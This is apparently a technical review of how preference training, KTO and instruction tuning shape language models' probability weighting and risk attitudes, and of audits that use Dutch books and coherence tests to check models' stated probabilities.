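To use raters' comparisons in RLHF, developers have to turn them into a score for any answer the model might give. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the usual method. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the rule that researchers use to model choices between gambles, with answers in place of gambles. The scoring model, or reward model, learns values of r that fit the raters' choices. Developers then adjust the language model to raise its average reward, minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its answers have drifted from those of the starting model. (This β has nothing to do with the β that measures consistency in gamble experiments.) Without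 the penalty, a model can gain reward by writing text that is no longer grammatical. The best policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for giving each answer y, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model's policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000 or a sure $20. The raters judge the model's advice by what each option would be worth to them. They weight probabilities according to the 1992 human estimates and value money linearly, so the ticket is worth $55 to them. If every $20 of value adds one unit of reward, advice to take the ticket gets a reward of 2.75 and advice to take the $20 gets 1. The difference of 1.75 means raters prefer the ticket advice 85% of the time. Training with β = 1 multiplies the model's odds of giving that advice by e^1.75, or about 5.75, so a model that began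 at 50:50 ends up recommending the ticket about 85% of the time.

| What the ticket is worth to raters | Raters preferring the ticket advice | Model's ticket advice, β = 1 | Model's ticket advice, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 (human weights, linear money) | 85% | 85% | 97% |
| $37 (human weights, exponent of 0.88) | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| $10 (expected value) | 38% | 38% | 27% |

With a weaker penalty, the model recommends the option most raters prefer more often than the raters themselves choose it. The result also depends on how often the model recommended the ticket before training. With β = 1 and the $55 raters, a model that recommended it 10% of the time before training would do so 39% of the time afterwards.

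The model's probability judgement need not change. It can still say that the ticket has a 1% chance, and raters who can read the question would presumably mark it down for saying 5.5%. The comparisons also don't record why raters preferred the ticket, so raters who enjoy lotteries or misread the odds produce the same training data as raters with human probability weights. The example also assumes that raters see questions like this one. They mostly judge explanations, code and ordinary prose, so the model would have to learn to favour long shots in gambles from a few direct examples, or from something vaguer such as a liking for encouraging answers.

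### Prospect theory inside the training objective

Ethayarajh and colleagues also built prospect theory into a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Where RLHF and DPO need pairs of answers, KTO needs only a label saying whether a single answer was good or bad. It treats the change in an answer's probability as a gain or a loss:

z = log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π is the model in training, so z is positive when training has made the answer more likely. KTO compares z with a reference point, an average of z over the model's possible answers, and passes the difference through a curve that flattens in both directions. Prospect theory's value function has this general shape, but its exponent of 0.88 made the optimisation unstable, so KTO uses a logistic curve. KTO also replaces the usual loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 with two adjustable numbers, one for good answers and one for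 bad.

KTO omits the weighting function because raters don't see the model's distribution of answers. Someone who reads one answer can't tell whether the model would give it half the time or one time in a thousand, so they have no probability to distort. That reasoning is sound for the probability that the model gives an answer, but it doesn't cover the probabilities described in the answer. If raters overweight the ticket's 1% chance, their approval of the ticket advice carries the overweighting into KTO, just as their comparisons carry it into RLHF.

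KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, on tasks such as mathematics and on open-ended answers judged by people and GPT-4. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that DPO and a standard RLHF algorithm belong to the same family of "human-aware" objectives, which treat answers as gains and losses from a reference point. KTO uses prospect theory to describe how people value a model's answers, with the aim of making training work better. A model trained with KTO therefore won't necessarily choose between gambles as the theory predicts.

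Reinforcement learning can include the weighting function when the agent's own payoffs are uncertain. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) trained simulated agents to maximise the prospect theory value of their total reward instead of its average. They assume that the designer knows the value and weighting functions from surveys or earlier experiments. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy after each trial run in proportion to the reward earned, but in their version the adjustment also depends on how steep the weighting curve is at the probability of doing at least that well. For an agent that always takes the ticket and has γ = 0.61, a win counts for about three times its face value.

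Such an agent may do best by choosing at random, which expected utility never requires. Suppose the sure amount is $50 and the agent values money linearly. The ticket is worth about $55 to it. A policy of taking the ticket three times in four and the $50 otherwise has a 0.75% chance of $1,000 and a 25% chance of $50. With rank-dependent weights, its value is

w(0.2575) × 50 + w(0.0075) × 950 ≈ 0.295 × 50 + 0.047 × 950 ≈ $59

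The mixture is worth more than either option, because it gives up only a little of the overweighted chance of $1,000 and gains an overweighted chance of $50. An adviser trained in this way would sometimes give two identical users opposite recommendations, because its objective ranks this above giving both the same one. Lepel and Barakat's agents are not language models, but their method shows what it would involve to train human weights into a model deliberately. The objective in standard feedback training has no term for probability weighting.

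### The certainty effect before and after tuning

The first comparison to bear on decision weights is from the GPT-3 era. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour an outcome because it is certain. Their example has two questions:

- $4,000 with an 80% chance, or $3,000 for certain.
- $4,000 with a 20% chance, or $3,000 with a 25% chance.

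The second question only divides both chances by four, so expected utility requires preferring the same option in both questions, as it does for the Allais choices. The 1992 human parameters favour the certain $3,000 in the first question and the $4,000 gamble in the second. The bias score is the share of answers choosing the $3,000 option when it is certain, minus the share choosing it when it is not. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the largest possible effect in the human direction.

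| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After instruction tuning and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | not tested |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model, and the one trained with RLHF scored highest. But the base models' low scores are hard to interpret. Itzhak and colleagues took the tuned models' choices from their written answers, but compared the probabilities that base models assigned to the candidate answers. A base model whose answers depended more on the wording than on the payoffs would score about zero without being rational.

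Random variation can also produce a positive score. Dividing both chances by four shrinks the difference in expected utility, which moves choices closer to 50-50. Under the usual logistic choice rule, a risk-averse chooser with linear weights who takes the $3,000 option 90% of the time in the first question takes it only 63% of the time in the second, for a score of 0.27. That is about the highest score this kind of noise can produce when the chances are divided by four. Noise could therefore account for nearly all of the effect in the instruction-tuned models, but not for the score of 0.67. This leaves the difference between two commercial models, both long since replaced by OpenAI, as the strongest evidence that human feedback strengthens a humanlike response to certainty.

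Later work found that tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reported that OLMo-7B's certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 after instruction tuning, while T5's rose. The researchers also swapped the two models' instruction data, training each model three times on each dataset with different random seeds. Most OLMo versions still had negative scores and most T5 versions still had positive ones, whichever dataset they were trained on.

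Across 32 biases, the tuned models also resembled models with the same pretraining more than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well groups separate, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. This suggests that pretraining matters more, though 0.10 is still weak separation. The experiment varied instruction data but not human ratings, so it doesn't show what RLHF would have added.

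In the examples given, all of these gambles have chances of 20% or more. A certainty effect reflects the drop in weight from certainty to an 80% chance, at the upper end of the weighting curve, so a model could show this effect and still treat a 1% chance as 1%.

### Caution is a different change

Several studies have found that training changes a model's willingness to take risks. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B on data meant to make them harmless, helpful or honest, and one copy on all three kinds of data. They asked each model whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. The original model's answer was usually risk-neutral, but the answer from the copy trained on all three was risk-averse 98% of the time. That copy also invested the least when offered a risky asset with an equal chance of doubling or losing the stake.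 Telling the model to be risk-loving did not easily undo the change.

The caution also appeared in a forecasting task, in which the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much the companies would invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless version, and 0.001 for the version with all three kinds of training. Training on a single value improved the models' predictions of actual investment two quarters ahead, but the model with all three lost most of its predictive power unless the researchers accounted for the ethical content of the calls.

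These results come from one small model and from fine-tuning on ethical material, which is only part of what commercial developers do. They also can't show how the model weights small probabilities, because the investment question uses even odds. Its expected gain is zero however much the model invests, so a curved utility function, loss aversion or a low weight on a 50% chance would each be enough to make the model refuse. At other odds, general caution and human probability weighting can lead to opposite choices, as they do with the lottery ticket. If ethical training makes models cautious about all risks, it makes them less like people in how they treat long shots.

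*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a 13-item personal finance questionnaire, in which a higher total score means more appetite for risk. One item is a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8 before tuning and 25.6 after, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 26.9 to 22.7. All four scores fall in the "average" band.

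Tuning had a larger effect on how much a prompt could change the models' scores. Switching from a cautious prompt to an aggressive one raised the Llama base model's score from 21.4 to 31.2, and the tuned version's from 14.7 to 42.2. Tuned models were also more predictable. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility function to choices between lotteries, and the best one correctly predicted 70% of the Llama base model's choices and 94% of the tuned model's. For Qwen, the figures were 75% and 83%. For a reasoning model derived from Llama, the figure was only 60%.

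The paper describes the less predictable models as the pretrained and RLHF-aligned ones, but comparing them with the more predictable models can't isolate the effect of human feedback. The tuned Llama model had also been through preference training, and the reasoning model had learned from a larger model's written reasoning. Because the paper fits utilities rather than probability weighting functions, its results show that tuning made the choices more orderly, but not whether the probability weights became closer to linear.

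Training designed to set a model's risk attitude can do so precisely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. They then fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Wang and colleagues also found that further training changed risk preferences more reliably than prompts did. So a developer who wanted a model to weight probabilities linearly, or as people do, could probably train it on examples generated from a formula, without relying on raters' preferences.

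### Changes in the probabilities models state

A comparison of stated probabilities covers more model families. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models separately for the chance that something succeeds and the chance that it fails, such as passing or not passing an exam. Their measure, which they call Skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent. They ran 60 such scenarios on eleven base models and on the chat versions of the same models.

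| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
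| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

All five Qwen models and Mistral moved down, while all four Llama models and Gemma moved up. The models in each pair share their architecture and pretraining, so the later training must have caused the shift, and its effect evidently varies. Some of the figures are shaky because the researchers could read only about 11% of the Mistral base model's answers and about 60% of those from the two larger Llama base models.

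Skew measures incoherence, and its sign shows whether a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more or less than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive Skew as optimism, but the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped. A model scores +15 whether it gives success 70% and failure 45% or the reverse. A very optimistic model that puts every success at 90% and every failure at 10% scores zero.

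Read this way, the table says that chat training brought the average total closer to 100% in five pairs and moved it further away in six. Whether chat training makes models more hopeful is a question that would need outcomes to check the forecasts against. (Training models specifically for coherence is a separate matter.)

The benchmark also includes 15 items that state the base rate, such as one saying that a programme accepts 25% of applicants. On these, all 16 current chat models in the main test repeated the stated figure, and the average error was zero. Most gamble experiments also state the odds. A model that repeats those odds accurately isn't misjudging the probability, but it may still give it a distorted weight when choosing. The scenarios without base rates had reasonable answers between 20% and 80%, so they don't test small probabilities either.

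Tuning can also make a model worse at producing answers at random in specified proportions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base and tuned models from three families, and the tuned model missed the target proportions by more in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the target and actual distributions grew by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The Mistral model had no RLHF stage, so human feedback isn't necessary for the effect. A tuned model might correctly state that 30% of people take a gamble and still be unable to take it in 30% of its own runs.

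The best evidence that raters' preferences shape how models handle uncertainty is about the words models use to express it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models from 2023 seldom expressed doubt, and that on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. After examining base models, tuned models, reward models and the human comparisons, they concluded that RLHF was a key contributor, because raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. The ticket example works the same way, except that the raters there like long shots rather than dislike hedging. The study shows that training can pass raters' preferences on to a model, but a model can sound too sure of its answer without giving any outcome too much weight.

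### One model at successive stages

Developers combine several kinds of training, so researchers usually can't tell which one mattered by comparing a model before and after training. Ge and colleagues could separate the effects of some of them with Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish intermediate versions. They gave their gambles to the versions produced by fine-tuning on examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

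| Model | γ after examples | γ after DPO | γ after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

When probabilities were stated, neither DPO nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. The three pairs of gambles can't determine γ precisely, so the quality of the fit is more informative. For both Think models, prospect theory predicted the choices almost perfectly at every stage, as it does for any model that consistently chooses by expected value. For the Instruct model, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.80 after training on examples, 0.82 after DPO and 0.73 at the end of training.

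The Instruct model began as a copy of the 7B Think model, taken after that model's first training stage, when the correlation was 1.00. Further training on example answers, without any preference data, was enough to make its choices erratic. Ge and colleagues suggest that this early stage is the main source of the split between reasoning and conversational models.

Results were less consistent across models when the options were presented as lists of past outcomes. The correlation for the 7B Think model rose from 0.61 after training on examples to 0.96 after DPO, so preference training may have helped it choose consistently when it had to work out the odds for itself. The larger Think model was already at 0.95, and the Instruct model barely improved, from 0.35 to 0.37. Since only one of the three models improved substantially, this is weak evidence for a general effect.

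Ge and colleagues did not test the pretrained base model, and their lowest stated probability is 10%. No known before-and-after comparison, for RLHF or for DPO, isolates stated probabilities of 1% or less. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same comparisons, changing only the raters' preferences between gambles, which would follow human weights for one copy and expected value for the other. Researchers could then ask both copies for the cash equivalents of gambles at 1% and 0.1%, with two non-zero prizes to separate weights from utilities. They would also need to ask for the probabilities, to check that the judgements had stayed the same.

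### Imitated text as a rival explanation

A model might also acquire human tendencies by reading about them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested this for loss aversion in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The models first read about a fictitious experiment in which people had been either loss-averse or unusually willing to gamble. They then had to accept or reject coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7.

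The models' choices reflected the people described to them. Qwen's estimated loss aversion was 1.74 after the first description and about 0.94 after the second, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. GPT-4o's estimate changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The number of participants mentioned in the description, 10,583 or 43, made no significant difference.

In another test, the models read the abstract of a real meta-analysis before choosing. GPT-4o's loss aversion was estimated at 1.79 after it read an abstract that put human loss aversion at 1.96, and at 1.04 after it read one that put it at 1.07. With no abstract, the estimate was 1.09. A paper that presents loss aversion as a bias thus made the model more biased. Bini and colleagues' summary of prospect theory had a similar effect on the models they were trying to correct.

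This result is weaker because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that behaves like the people in the abstract may just be following instructions. Another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments avoids this problem. They told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. The larger amount is enough to explain that preference, but the models still favoured Tenits when they later chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid in either currency. GPT-4o's explanations show that it took people's choices as evidence that they like Tenits better.

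All of these experiments changed the prompt and not the training data. They show that a model readily copies behaviour described in its prompt, which makes it plausible that pretraining on a century of lottery advertising and behavioural economics also affects its behaviour. But if imitation were the only cause, base models should already show the human pattern, and in the 2023 comparison their certainty scores were close to zero. The swapped-data experiment suggests that pretraining creates a disposition that appears only after the model has been tuned to answer questions.

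In the formula for the trained policy, imitated text shapes the starting model π₀ and raters shape the reward r. Removing a bias from the ratings would therefore not remove it from the model. In the ticket example, a base model that had learned from pro-lottery text to recommend the ticket 80% of the time would still recommend it 71% of the time after training with expected-value raters and β = 1.

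### Correcting for biased raters

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving suspect comparisons less influence. Another language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias affected a rater's choice. The comparison then gets a reliability of

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which b falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In the Bradley-Terry formula, b multiplies the difference in reward, so an unreliable choice says little about which answer is better.

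The method was tested on a large set of questions covering 29 cognitive biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before tuning, about 2% after ordinary training on the biased comparisons, and 67.6% after training with the reliability correction. The fall to 2% shows that a model can adopt a systematic error in its feedback and even exaggerate it, as in the ticket example when β is small.

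The correction depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time. It improved by at most one percentage point for the four on which the judge did little better than chance. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the judge systematically got wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. They did not test probability weighting. Real raters are also less uniform than simulated ones.

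The method could reverse the model's advice about the ticket. Suppose 85 of 100 comparisons favour the ticket and 15 favour the $20. If the judge considers every preference for the ticket biased and gives it a reliability of 0.1, while preferences for the $20 keep a reliability of 1, the best-fitting difference in reward falls from about 1.75 to about −0.87. An initially indifferent model would then recommend the ticket about 30% of the time instead of 85%.

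Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the weights are mistakes or legitimate preferences. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but answer that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown them to be less rational. That is a good answer for errors of logic, such as judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone. A preference for the ticket is harder to classify, because the experiments show that people have it but not that it is a mistake. Someone would have to decide whether it is a mistake before telling the judge what to look for.

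## Audits of whether models' stated probabilities are coherent

An auditor can check whether a model's probabilities contradict one another without knowing the outcomes or deciding whether a taste for long shots is a mistake. If a model gives a lottery ticket a 5.5% chance of winning and a 91.2% chance of losing, at least one figure is wrong because the two don't add up to 100%. Researchers have found such contradictions in models from GPT-3.5 to those of late 2026, although the best recent models come close to coherence on many questions. These audits test only probability judgements, so a model could pass them and still weight a 1% chance as people do.

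### Sums that should come to zero

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them concerning the weather in England and half politics and society. For each pair, such as rain and cold, they asked for the probability of each event alone and of combinations such as both or either. For a coherent forecaster, these sums are always zero:

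- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

When psychologists ask people such questions, the first sum averages about zero but the second is positive. The four models' answers showed the same pattern.

One explanation of the human pattern, called the Bayesian Sampler, is that a person imagines N instances, counts how often the event occurs in them, and then moves the result towards one half because a few instances are weak evidence. If the underlying probability is θ, the average judgement is

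(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, the judgement is 80% of θ plus 10 percentage points, so 1% becomes 10.8% and 99% becomes 89.2%. These two still add up to 100%, and asking about an event and its opposite would not reveal the distortion. The second sum above does reveal it, because it adds the extra 10 points twice and subtracts them only once.

This distortion resembles probability weighting because it raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. But it affects the stated probability itself, so it is an error regardless of one's view of risk attitudes.

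Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict the next word produces something like this process. Their data can't establish this because, as they acknowledge, a rival theory based on random noise fits the answers about as well, and a forecaster who said 50% to everything would also get zero for the first sum and a positive number for the second. Within each model family, the larger model deviated less.

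### The largest guaranteed profit

Checking a few chosen sums can miss contradictions that involve other combinations of events. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, check every combination at once by computing the best Dutch book against a model's answers. Suppose the model states probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events. List every outcome that the events can distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. An opponent stakes bᵢ on event i at the price pᵢ, where a negative stake is a bet against the event. The opponent then chooses the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible:

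L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

The limit on total stakes stops the opponent from multiplying a sure profit indefinitely. Finding L(p), the largest sure profit within that limit, is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. L(p) is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

L(p) is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest gap on any single event. If some coherent set lies within d of the model's answers on every event, then under that set each bet has an expected profit of at most d per unit staked. The whole portfolio's expected profit is therefore at most d, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. The minimax theorem, which allows the order of the maximum and the minimum to be swapped, shows that the opponent can always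 earn the full distance.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's worst cases, a model forecast a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. Suppose an opponent can trade bets at prices set by these probabilities, and each bet pays a third of a unit if the return falls in its range. The opponent buys bets on the two smaller ranges for 0.2611 in total and sells a bet on the full range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased bets pays what the opponent owes on the sold one. Otherwise nobody owes anything, so the opponent keeps 0.0111 either way. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 would make them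 coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar ran this test on 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, for 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as different users might.

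GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. On 15 of the 100 stock-days, the profit was at least 0.005, more than rounding to four decimal places could explain (at most 0.00005). Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, nearly a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between a probability and what happened) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

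The models may have differed in knowledge more than their narrow range of Brier scores suggests. The Brier score squares errors, so a probability that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Daily returns are also mostly unpredictable. If they followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, close to the middle of the models' range. Accuracy would probably vary more on questions where knowledge helps more.

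Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding questions about the joint behaviour of two stocks raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some of that increase could come from asking more questions, since extra events can raise L(p) but never lower it. However, closely linked sets of questions still produced more incoherence than loosely linked sets of the same size. The same model's forecasts for single trading days two, five and ten years ahead had average profits of 0.007 to 0.008, although nobody can check the forecasts' accuracy for years.

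### Remarks, wording and ways of asking

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes they tried made the answers significantly less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The worst were a remark that the person felt optimistic about the stock and one that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. The 70% note probably made the answers less coherent because it accompanied questions about opposite events. If a model moves towards 70% for both a rise and a fall, its probabilities will add up to more than 100%.

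Giving the model useful information didn't reliably make its answers more coherent. Stating how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then apply judgement made its answers much less coherent. Adding a relevant news headline also made them less coherent. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases.

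When Andrews and Sarkar instead asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced the incoherence, while pairing events with weaker logical links increased it. The model can therefore produce a coherent set of forecasts, but doesn't do so when asked one question at a time. Few users who want a single forecast would think to ask about all 14 events. These prompt experiments covered only one model, so others may respond differently.

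How coherent a model appears also depends on how the auditor extracts its probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They used 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels, and asked for the probability that each label applied and the probability that it did not. The two should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the next word. With the second method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

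Jev's developer advertises calibrated decisions, but calibration on one form of a question doesn't guarantee coherence across forms. Suppose a model gives "the claim is supported" a probability of 70% for each claim in a group, and 70% of the claims are supported. The model is calibrated on that question, even if it also gives "the claim is not supported" a probability of 60% for each of the same claims. Software that acts on any probability above 50% would then treat both statements as true. Jev had a milder version of this problem. When Li and colleagues asked it about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

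### Probabilities that depend on a hidden cause

Recent models pass many of the simpler tests. Cho and Koshiyama, for instance, found that on their English questions, three of five chat models never rated two events together as likelier than one of them alone. A harder test uses the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X if z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X if z₂) + …

where exactly one of the causes z₁, z₂ and so on holds. In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied it to seven frontier models with causes that they had to infer. In one type of question, a model reads a news source's record of past reports and judges whether a new report is true. The hidden cause is whether the source is careful or careless.

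Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a source being careful, and a 90% probability to its report being true if the source is careful and 50% if not. These answers imply that the report is true with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. If the model gives 80% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. Potash measured such gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 1.39 for 80% and 1.05 for 74%, so the gap here is 0.34.

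To separate steady contradictions from random variation, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. The persistent gap is what remains after an allowance for changes between wordings. (It gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average.)

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
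| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce its gap, while Gemini's contradictions largely persisted when questions were reworded. All seven models did well on the synthetic questions that gave every probability as a number. The larger gaps came from verbal descriptions such as "usually" and from claims that combined several linked facts. More reasoning wasn't associated with more coherence, even though GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900.

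Potash could compute the correct answer to every question, which made it possible to compare coherence with accuracy. Within each model, larger gaps between two answers to the same question went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, because if two answers are far apart, at least one is far from the truth. The gap is still a useful warning when nobody knows the right answer, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the less accurate answer tended to be the direct one for Gemini and the one built up from the causes for Haiku.

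### Losses from incoherent updating

Coherence can also fail over time. A forecaster's current probability should equal the weighted average of the probabilities they would give after each possible result of the next piece of evidence. Suppose a model gives a 74% chance that regulators will approve a drug. It assigns a 60% probability to a good trial result, which would raise its estimate to 90%. Any other result would lower the estimate to 40%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%, four percentage points below its current estimate.

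An opponent can turn the difference into a sure profit. The opponent sells the model a bet for 74 cents that pays $1 if approval is granted. The opponent also pays the model 70 cents in return for a later payment, due when the trial result is out, of whatever price the model then gives as fair for the same bet. When the result arrives, the opponent collects that payment and uses it to buy an identical bet from the model. The two bets cancel out, and the model has lost 4 cents.

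In November 2026, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, proved how large such a loss can be. If the forecaster must always be able to cover what they might owe, the largest share of their wealth that an opponent can be certain of taking is

D / (1 + D)

where D is the greatest difference, over all events, between the current probability and the expected future one. With D = 0.04, the limit is about 3.8%.

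This bound limits only what an opponent can win with certainty, and losses from bad forecasts can be larger. Reason and colleagues tested statistical models, not language models, on choosing which data to collect next. Two standard formulas for making that choice always agree when the model is coherent, but for eight approximate models they disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. The harm from a disagreement depended on how accurate the model was, not on how incoherent it was.

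In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used games of twenty questions and an invented protein-classification task to study how language models update probabilities. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Modern reasoning models exactly reproduced the correct probabilities when a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close even when no exact formula was available.

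### Coherent but wrong

Andrews and Sarkar stress that their measure does not assess accuracy. If a model gives the lottery ticket a 5.5% chance of winning and a 94.5% chance of losing, no Dutch book can be made against it, even though the first figure is more than five times the true chance.

Even when errors at small probabilities cause contradictions, an average can hide them. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. A model gives each of ten tickets a 0.5% chance, five times the correct value, but correctly gives the group a 1% chance. An opponent sells it a $1 bet on each ticket for 5 cents in total and buys a $1 bet on the group for 1 cent, for a sure profit of 4 cents. Averaged over the eleven bets, the profit is $0.0036 per dollar staked, less than twice the average for GPT-OSS-120B. An error of half a percentage point adds little to this measure, whether the right answer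 is 50% or 0.1%.

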